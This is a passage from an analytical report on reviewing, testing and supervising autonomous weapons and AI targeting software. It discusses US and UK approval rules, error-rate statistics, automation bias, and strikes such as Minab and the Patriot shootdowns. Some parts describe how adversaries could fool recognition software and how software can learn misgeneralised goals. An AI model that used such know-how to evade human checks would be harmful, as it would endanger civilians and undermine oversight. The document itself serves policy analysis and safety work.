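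Lawyers reviewing an ordinary bomb can work from a few fixed facts, such as its blast radius and how far from the aim point it usually lands. For the loitering munition, they also need to know what the software mistakes for a rocket launcher, in what light and on what kind of road. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2016 that lawyers might need technical insight or even simulations to judge such behaviour, which they lack because conventional reviews never required them. It suggested making reviews more standardised and centralised, or giving them more resources.

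Legal approval will often be conditional. A munition that is lawful on a desert road may be unlawful in a market town, so lawyers can approve it only for some surroundings. Commanders then have to turn those conditions into limits on each mission.

The approval also covers only the software that the lawyers examined. A one-time review suits a bomb, because it stays the same for decades. But if a supplier retrains a munition's recognition software every month, each update changes the part of the weapon that matters most for distinguishing civilians from soldiers, even though its casing and name stay the same.

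### Two approvals under Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires testing and a legal review for all the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons it covers. Autonomous weapons outside four exempt categories also need a senior review. The directive bans no type of weapon. It is the latest public version and, as Scharre (2023) notes in *NOTEWORTHY*, the first major update since the 2012 original.

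If the US Army wanted the loitering munition from the earlier example, three officials would have to approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The Army could not avoid this senior review by arguing that an operator had "selected" rocket launchers as a group, because the directive's glossary limits a specific target group to something like one particular formation of tanks and excludes a general class or model.

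| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations have shown that the system, doctrine and training allow it |
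| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within the intended limits, or else stops them or asks the operator | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use take account of it | No separate item |
| Failures and tampering | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and staff monitor changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
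| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate and the controls are easy to understand |
| AI ethics principles | Plans exist for following them | Use will be consistent with them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

The two stages differ mainly in the evidence they require. Officials review a design and plans at the first stage and should see results at the second. The list for the second stage has no separate item on whether the finished munition stays within its time and area limits, but the directive's general policy requires tests to provide confidence that it does, so a careful official would ask about it anyway.

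Laboratory research and first prototypes need no senior approval, because formal development begins only after the early design work. Fielding a weapon means putting it into operational use, even if it is still a prototype. Including prototypes is sensible, because otherwise an army could use a weapon in war indefinitely without approval by calling it an experiment.

The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected, but sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. Some such balance is unavoidable, because a weapon that never fires makes no wrongful attacks. The directive assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but gives no values for them.

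### The exemptions and the waiver

The broadest exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons that are not designed to act autonomously in any mode. Another covers supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or occupied bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. A similar exemption covers the supervised defence of drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Both apply only if the weapon fires at objects, such as missiles or drones, and not at people. The last exemption covers weapons, such as jammers, that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

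The defensive exemptions are easy to justify, since a Phalanx gun has a narrow job and a crew watching it. The semi-autonomous exemption is riskier because it depends on how the weapon is meant to be used, so a company might avoid the review by writing a manual that tells crews to mark each target first. The directive does forbid commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon outside its category without specific approval. Pentagon procurement rules must also require officials to document each decision that a weapon is exempt, but outsiders can't see those documents.

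Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for clarity about who decides whether a weapon needs a review. The directive leaves each military department to submit its own weapons for review. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon can advise a department on whether a weapon needs approval, but only if the department asks.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define the phrase or set an expiry date for a waiver. The waiver removes the three signatures and the list of items the officials must verify, but the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality remain. A unit that needs a weapon within weeks will be under pressure to shorten the testing and legal review too.

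No one outside the government can tell how often the procedure has stopped or changed a weapon. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or every one that did had received a waiver. In August 2023 a senior Pentagon expert said that the process had started but the details were classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

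Congress has since passed three laws that require the Pentagon to keep it informed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The first requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days. The second requires it to report to them every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The third requires it to notify Congress of any waiver, and also extended the yearly reports to cover legal reviews, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. None of these laws requires the Pentagon to inform the public.

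### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that. It directed agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also called for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, and defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It ordered standard testing methods within 120 days and plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. An updated directive could satisfy the memorandum with either stronger or weaker checks.

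Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, expected weaker safeguards. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) argued that cutting safeguards or disrupting reviews could lead to attacks on American or allied troops and on civilians in host countries. An ally might close its bases or airspace to US forces after such an attack, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into carrying one out. Gallego also asked whether the Pentagon group then developing autonomous warfare had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had still disclosed little about how it applies its autonomous weapons directive.

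The deadline was 3 September. That week, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* treated the update as still to come. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one since. No replacement appears to have been published, but the 2023 text may no longer be in force.

*Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports a related order from November 2026, in which Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". Drones have been flying over American bases, and slow approval can get people killed, so it is reasonable to record the risks of delay. But officials now have to record a risk when they refuse a request and not when they approve one. The Pentagon could correct this by also requiring them to record the known risks of each approval.

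### The Senate committee's text

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put its own rules for autonomous weapons into its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. If the bill became law with these rules, a defence secretary could no longer remove them by revising a directive. Most of the text follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

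The draft keeps the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" but specifies more of what it involves. A weapon would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise it and give them enough data to do so
- include a way to intervene or end an attack
- include fail-safes that enable manual control
- keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

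The draft would also write the existing review process into law, set criteria for testing, and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would ban using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The ban would not cover using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to prohibit in a separate bill.

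A strict reading of the requirements for supervision and intervention would rule out a drone with no antenna, like the one that hit Zaporizhzhia. The directive does not rule out such drones, because it also accepts a weapon that ends an attack by itself when it can't keep within its limits. The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of them.

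The House Armed Services Committee had approved a less detailed version on 5 June. It tells the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive but leaves more of the substance to the department. Liang thought it uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate text, and it is still unclear whether it has. The Senate draft would also create a military command for robotic and autonomous systems. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the officials setting up such a command were still planning on 30 November for the possibility that Congress would pass no legislation for it, which suggests that the bill had not become law by then.

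The budget of the Pentagon's operational test office may matter more than the wording of its duties. The Senate draft would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. Under the directive, it already oversees standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for the largest programmes, and directs what data the armed services collect after a weapon enters service. But in 2026 the Pentagon proposed to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. If Congress agreed to both, the office would have more weapons to examine and a third of the money. The armed services could do more of the testing themselves, but they also buy the weapons, so the testing would be less independent.

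### How Britain sorts its systems

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its rules for military AI, in November 2024. The rules cover all AI in defence, including the decision-support software that the American directive leaves out because it is not a weapon. Project teams assess the ethical risks of their work, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. Each main branch of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for this process. Military lawyers carry out the Article 36 review separately.

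In the American system, a program that proposes a hundred buildings a day for bombing needs no senior review, however many people its mistakes might kill. The British approach sorts systems by risk, so it should require senior review for such a program. But risk ratings are subjective, and the first one comes from a team that wants its project to go ahead. The American test is cruder but harder to argue around, at least for a weapon that plainly selects its own targets. A roadmap could combine the two by requiring senior approval for every autonomous weapon outside the defensive exemptions and for any other system whose errors could kill many people.

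Neither country's rules give a maximum error rate, so whoever signs has to decide whether the test results are good enough.

### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose testers show the munition's software one civilian vehicle after another, and it never mistakes any of them for a rocket launcher. The true error rate could still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers rule out any rate that would have produced such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the solution of

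(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 600 trials without an error, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.5%, the figure the officer was given. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without an error. If any errors occur, they need more trials.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
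|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

A munition that only just meets the standard will usually fail the test. If its true error rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, it has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. If its true rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 75%. A more lenient test would pass more weapons that do not meet the standard, though manufacturers may complain that the stricter test is unfair.

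Repeated attempts can also make a passing result misleading. If a company may retest an unchanged munition whenever it fails, a munition with a 5% chance of passing each test has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Testers should therefore fix the number of trials in advance and report every attempt to the officials who approve the weapon.

Independent trials are harder to get than they seem. The software in the earlier example fails only in fog, which occurs on one mission in 200, and gets all 200 looks on that mission wrong. Its average error rate is 1 in 200. If testers fly 60 missions, there is a 74% chance that they never encounter fog and so record 12,000 looks without an error. If they treat each look as a separate trial, the formula gives an upper bound of 1 in 4,000, which makes the software seem at least 20 times better than it is. If they count each mission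 as one trial instead, they get a much weaker but valid upper bound of 1 in 20 on the rate of bad missions.

Flying 3,000 live missions would be slow and expensive, so most trials will have to be simulated. The directive calls for modelling and simulation whenever feasible. Engineers can run a simulated munition through a million streets overnight, but the result holds only for those simulated streets. If the simulation lacks mud, no number of runs will show how the software performs in mud. Live trials are then most useful for checking the simulation, by repeating some of its scenes on a real range and comparing the results.

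Testers can check only some of what the law requires before a system is used. They can count how often the software mistakes a crane truck for a launcher, but they can't determine in advance whether destroying a real launcher would justify the expected deaths in the house next door, because that depends on what the launcher is doing that day.

### Changed surroundings and a deceptive enemy

The formula holds only for conditions like those tested. Suppose a weapon completes 3,000 trials without an error, 2,900 on dry roads and 100 in snow. The upper bound on its overall error rate is 1 in 1,000, but the upper bound in snow, based on only 100 trials, is 3%. An officer deploying it in snow who was told only the overall figure would expect a much more reliable weapon than the tests support. Test reports should therefore give a separate result for each important condition and list any untested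 conditions.

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) argues that even rigorously tested systems may behave unpredictably and harmfully in the field. One reason it gives is goal misgeneralisation, in which software learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. For example, if most launchers in the training pictures stood beside trees, the software may partly have learned to look for trees. It would then do well on a wooded test range but badly in a town with tree-lined streets. Testers can look for this problem by placing the same launcher against different backgrounds, but they may miss it if they don't think of the right ones.

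An enemy makes this worse by looking for the conditions in which the weapon fails. Suppose the software misreads 1 vehicle in 1,000 because a ladder rack, seen from a certain angle, resembles a launch rail. That mistake is rare in ordinary traffic, but an enemy who discovers it can put ladder racks on 50 aid trucks and film what happens, which is the kind of provocation Gallego fears. More often, the enemy will build cheap wooden launchers to make the attacker waste munitions, or change the outline of its real launchers.

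The directive requires tests against "adaptive adversaries", and the usual method is a red team, a group that tries to defeat the weapon as an enemy would. But if the team fails, no formula can turn that result into an upper bound on the chance that an enemy will succeed. If ten engineers try for a month to fool the munition and can't, the result shows only that those ten couldn't do it in that time. The team should at least have a copy of the munition and its software, because an enemy will probably recover one, as the Ukrainians did in Zaporizhzhia.

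### Retesting after updates

A weapon's software has to change once the weapon is in service, if only because enemies change their camouflage. The directive requires tests before fielding to show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. After the initial operational tests, any change must undergo suitable testing to ensure that it has not damaged critical safety features. A change needs a new senior review if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the weapon falls outside the earlier approval.

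The directive also calls for extra tests of each new "operating state", such as searching, tracking or attacking. This works well for conventional software, in which engineers can list the states and the permitted moves between them. It works less well for image recognition, because a retrained munition may still search, track and attack in the same order but recognise different vehicles as launchers. The general duty to test any change covers this case, but someone has to notice that a small file has changed the weapon considerably.

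Suppose a team can run 100 good live trials a day. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 30 days without an error. If the supplier sends an update every week, the team will never finish testing one version before the next arrives. Delaying an update that corrects a fault endangering civilians also leaves them at risk for longer.

Testers can save time by keeping the sensor recordings from earlier trials and running each new version of the software on them. This shows whether an update has made the software worse at anything it used to do well. Some of the recordings should stay hidden from the developers, who might otherwise tune the software to them without meaning to. The collection also needs new recordings from the front so that the tests include current camouflage.

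The amount of retesting can also depend on what has changed. A new radio driver might need only a check that it does not affect targeting. A new target profile or a retrained recognition model should be tested as a new weapon and reviewed again by lawyers. In an emergency, commanders could give such an update to a few units first, with a low cap on attacks, while testers finish their work. This is testing on the battlefield, so it is defensible only where few civilians are present or the old version is clearly more dangerous.

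A legal approval could name the software version it covers and list the changes that would void it. Crews could then check the version number before launch, and a munition with unapproved recognition software would stay on the ground until someone had tested the software.

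## How well operators judge what the machine proposes

Testing can reduce errors in targeting software but never eliminate them, and armies usually rely on a person to catch the rest. The number that person catches depends heavily on working conditions, which are often poor.

Suppose the program in the earlier example proposes a hundred buildings a day as targets, and an officer has a few minutes to check each one. Her screen shows a label, coordinates and the satellite picture the program used, so she can check whether the proposal makes sense but not whether the label is still true. Aircraft are waiting, and her commander asks every evening how many targets she has cleared. The program was right the last two hundred times she checked closely, so she now checks less closely. If it proposes the wrong building tomorrow, she will probably approve it, and the log will show that a human made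 the decision.

Her growing trust is an example of automation bias, and better software can make it worse, because people stay more alert when an aid is often wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review of experiments in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

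People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice when it is right. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. Simply telling operators to distrust the machine is therefore a bad remedy for trusting it too much.

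### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system whose software classifies whatever the radar tracks and either recommends what to shoot at or, in automatic mode, fires by itself.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. A British board of inquiry published its account of the incident in 2004. The Patriot software compared each track with criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The descending Tornado met these criteria, which were broad enough to cover such missiles from all over the world, although the crew only had to worry about the few that Iraq might own. The battery then sent a radio signal that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically. The Tornado did not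 answer, probably because its equipment had lost power. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not easily compare their screen with the wider picture of air traffic.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether a missile was about to hit them, and they fired. The board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that this crew's training had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

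Ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, in which the automated aid first made an error and an organisation used to leaving the automated settings on failed to catch it.

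The British board's recommendations covered the classification criteria, the crews' rules and training, and the identification equipment. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties. With thousands of friendly flights for every missile, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill someone eventually. The system ran largely automatically because its designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, which never came. The task force wanted better identification, a shared air picture and more involvement by operators, supported by new software, displays and training.

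More operator involvement would have done little without the shared air picture. A crew with full authority to hold fire will probably still fire if it sees only the software's label and a fast-approaching dot.

### What experiments have measured

Horowitz and Kahn ran one of the largest experiments on automation bias, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so its findings about familiarity with AI are partly out of date.

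Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some of the features hidden. They gave an answer and then, in most rounds, received a recommendation from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They could then change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the teammate as extensively tested or still in testing.

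Overall, participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from the algorithm, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in the machine. A half-day course for army officers could therefore make them overconfident too.

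But some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The participants also had good reason to want help. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than tossing a coin, so the study is better evidence about people who can't do the task than about trained specialists.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were also no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants had enough information to check the AI's advice, cadets followed wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

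The cadets also changed their answers more often when their adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the civilians.

The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, a figure that is probably misleading. If accurate, it would make under-trust a far bigger problem than over-trust. But the cadets' total of 516 trials is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received any advice from the AI, so that total must include many rounds in which correct advice confirmed a correct first answer and they had nothing to change.

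Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that West Point's training explains the cadets' results. The cadets were much better at the task from the start, getting 77% correct in practice against 52% for the civilians. They had also chosen a military career, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar to everyone. The adjustment for practice scores accounts for only some of these differences.

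Both experiments may well understate the problem in real targeting. Participants committed to their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas an officer who reviews a target list sees the machine's answer first. The cadets were also working for bonus points worth 0.1% of a course, without the pressure of aircraft waiting for their decision. Neither experiment could measure what people miss when the machine gives no warning, for example when a program does not flag that a building is now a school.

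Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. There don't seem to be comparable figures for serving targeting officers, who have more experience and work under much more pressure.

### Lavender

The best-known case of people reviewing machine proposals in bulk is Israel's use of the Lavender program in Gaza, and much about it is still disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. Some said they spent around 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence,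 and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues say in a footnote that the reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. They cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation and attribute the results to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement. This does not establish how long anyone spent on a target.

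The two explanations are compatible, since a commander who accepts one error in ten has little reason to allow time for a long review. But they call for different remedies. More time would have helped if reviewers were rushed. However, if their commanders had decided to tolerate that many errors, reviewers might have approved much the same list even with an hour for each name.

### Maven and the school in Minab

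The US Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sensors and databases to help staff find targets. Like other decision-support software, it falls outside the UN definition. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven before 2026 to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

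The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. On the first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab.

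A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian officials give a higher toll. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. But satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016, and the school had its own website, according to Air Force Times.

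Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress that the school sat on an active cruise missile site, as The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief* (2026) reports. That might explain why planners were interested in the area, but not why they missed the school.

Most explanations of the mistake come from anonymous officials, and the press accounts differ. According to EconoTimes's summary, Bloomberg's sources said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility and that Maven recommended it for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that work on target lists took minutes, when it had taken hours in earlier conflicts. Specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, did not assess the site.

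*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says three people told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the targeting platform contained alerts about it. According to The Decoder's summary, the Los Angeles Times instead reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the targeting staff missed the note because their systems did not exchange data.

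These accounts describe separate failures. Staff who approved a bad recommendation because Maven had made it were showing automation bias. Staff who dismissed alerts in their own software were probably trying to keep up, rather than trusting the machine too much. Even a careful reviewer could not weigh a note stored in another system. All three failures may have happened, since many people handle each target. The headline of International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) goes further than the article's summary of the unreleased review, which lists outdated intelligence and reduced civilian-harm staffing as well as reliance on Maven.

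Old records misled American targeting staff long before Maven. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because officials had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases that should have caught the mistake still had the embassy at its old address. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that working from outdated imagery is common, but that a picture is only the start of the checks. He called the Minab strike a failure in basic targeting standards. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which would be true with or without AI. The software's main contribution may have been speed. When building a target list takes minutes instead of hours, staff lose time in which they might have looked for a newer picture, unless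 a commander deliberately restores it.

Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. This could be true without being reassuring, because software can pass on an outdated record while working as programmed. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a human made the final decision. Bloomberg also reported this, but did not establish what that person knew.

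The Pentagon had still not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November. They reached Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, whose official source attributed the delay to failures going back years. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress called for their release in July. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. Until the Pentagon releases the findings, outsiders cannot know how long anyone looked at the site, what the screen showed, or whether anyone overrode an alert.

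### What a careful review is worth

An army can truthfully say that a person approved every strike even if its reviewers miss most of the targeting program's errors. Suppose the program proposes 1,000 targets and 10% are wrong. Reviewers who catch a fifth of the errors leave 80 wrong targets on the list, and reviewers who catch four fifths leave 20.

| Proposals | Wrong proposals | Share of errors caught | Wrong targets approved |
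|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | A fifth | 80 |
| 1,000 | 100 | Four fifths | 20 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | Four fifths | 200 |
| 1,000 | 10 | A fifth | 8 |

In the third row, the software lets an army attack ten times as many targets. Even with good reviewers, the army approves 200 wrong ones, more than careless reviewers let through on the shorter list. A high catch rate does not protect civilians if the army uses the time it saves to strike more targets.

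In the last row, the software is much better and its reviewers have become complacent. This is the safest case in the table, so it would be a mistake to reject accurate software because people trust it. But the reviewers remove only two errors per 1,000 proposals. If the error rate climbs back to 10% because the enemy changes its behaviour or the records go out of date, equally complacent reviewers will let through 80 errors per 1,000.

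Good review also takes a lot of labour. At 20 seconds each, one person can review 1,000 proposals in less than six hours. At half an hour each, the work takes 500 hours, which would require about 42 people on 12-hour shifts to finish within a day. That is twice the number of people the 18th Airborne Corps needed for its whole targeting operation with Maven. Part of the apparent gain in efficiency may come from leaving out checks that people used to do.

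### Better screens and better information

A display can help by showing the information a reviewer would need to disagree with the machine. For a building, this includes the date of the latest image, the age of the record classifying it as military, and any evidence that it is not military. The cadets' results offer some support for this, since they relied less on an adviser when they knew its testing was incomplete. A display could also show how often the software has been wrong about similar targets in similar places.

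If CNN's sources are right, though, alerts about old intelligence already existed and people ignored them. The software could instead block a target from going forward until someone attaches a recent picture, with an override that only a senior officer can use and must sign. This would be slow on a day with 1,000 targets, and if most records are old, officers may start signing dozens of overrides. But a strike on a building that has been there for years can usually be delayed by an hour.

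Explaining the software's reasoning is a less certain remedy. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a UNIDIR study, Puscas (2022) finds that dashboards showing part of how an AI system reached its conclusion are useful, but warns that they add complexity, which can itself weaken control. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

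One way to apply this is to hide the software's label at first. The officer would look at a recent picture of the building and write down what it appears to be before learning that the program calls it a naval facility. In Minab, a recent picture might have shown a playground. People in the experiments also answered before they got advice, but neither experiment compared that order with the reverse, so its benefit is still a guess.

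### Training

People who review target lists need practice in recognising false alarms, as Patriot crews did. Puscas argues that operators need an accurate mental model of what their system can do, and that systems that keep learning after delivery require additional training. An officer who learned in March that the software confuses crane trucks with launchers may be watching for the wrong mistake by June, because the software's errors can change as it learns.

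The West Point study is the best available evidence that military education helps, but it is only suggestive. A stronger test would randomly assign officers to different courses, then measure how many wrong proposals each group catches and how many right ones it rejects. The second figure matters because a course that teaches only suspicion could lead to another mistaken shootdown like the one by the USS Vincennes. Training also has little effect when reviewers have too little time to apply it, such as when they are told to clear 300 targets by morning.

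### Seeded errors

An army can measure how well its reviewers catch bad proposals by planting some it knows are wrong. If staff mix 50 of these into a list of 1,000 and the reviewers catch 10, the catch rate is about 20%, with a plausible range of roughly 11% to 33%. The commander then knows that the review is closer to the first row of the table than to the second.

Airports use a similar method, in which software inserts images of guns and knives into X-rays of real luggage, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people who searched pictures for an object missed about 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Planting errors makes them more common, so people keep looking for them. Nobody seems to have published a trial of this method with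 military targeting staff.

The software must remove every planted target after review, because any that remain could lead the army to fire a missile at a place it already knew was harmless. The planted errors must also resemble real ones. Operators would easily spot a hospital with a red cross on its roof, so using such examples would overstate how often they catch real errors. Staff should use mistakes from past operations, including buildings whose purpose changed after the last picture was taken.

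### Second reviewers and minimum times

If two reviewers each catch four fifths of the errors independently, only 4 of the 100 wrong targets get through. But reviewers can make the same errors, as munitions with the same software do, and two people with the same outdated records may miss the same 20. Several checks failed to stop the Belgrade bombing for much the same reason. A second reviewer is most useful when they have different information and a different boss. The civilian-harm specialists could have provided roughly that in Minab.

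Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Software suits some of this work because it can search thousands of sites for newer pictures or a school's website without tiring. But it will repeat the original error if it consults the same database, and reviewers may become even less careful once they know that a second program has checked the first.

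A minimum review time is the easiest rule to write and to audit, but there is hardly any direct evidence that it works. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time. More time also helps only if the reviewer has enough information to examine. The lieutenant in the earlier example saw only a red box and would have learned nothing more from a longer review.

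For planned attacks on buildings, a sensible rule would set a minimum review time and specify the checks to be done in it, such as finding a recent picture and searching for schools and clinics nearby. It could also cap how many targets one person may approve in a shift, so that commanders who want a longer list have to find more reviewers. An air-defence crew with only a minute to stop an incoming attack cannot follow such a rule, so its protection against mistakes has to come earlier, from tight classification criteria, working identification equipment and practice with false alarms.

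## Supervising and stopping weapons already launched

Even after an officer approves the wrong building and a missile is launched, the people inside may survive if someone notices the mistake and calls the missile off. To do that, the crew needs a working link to the missile, a current picture of the target, enough time to decide, and a weapon that will respond to an abort command. They need all of these at once, usually just before impact, when they are hardest to get.

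### Why drones lose their link near the target

Suppose a pilot is flying a drone towards a truck 10 kilometres away, and a jammer protects the truck. When the drone is 500 metres from the jammer, it is about 20 times closer to the jammer than to the pilot. In open air, radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so if both transmit at equal power, the jammer's signal is about 400 times as strong as the pilot's when it reaches the drone. As the drone descends, trees and buildings also block the pilot's signal.

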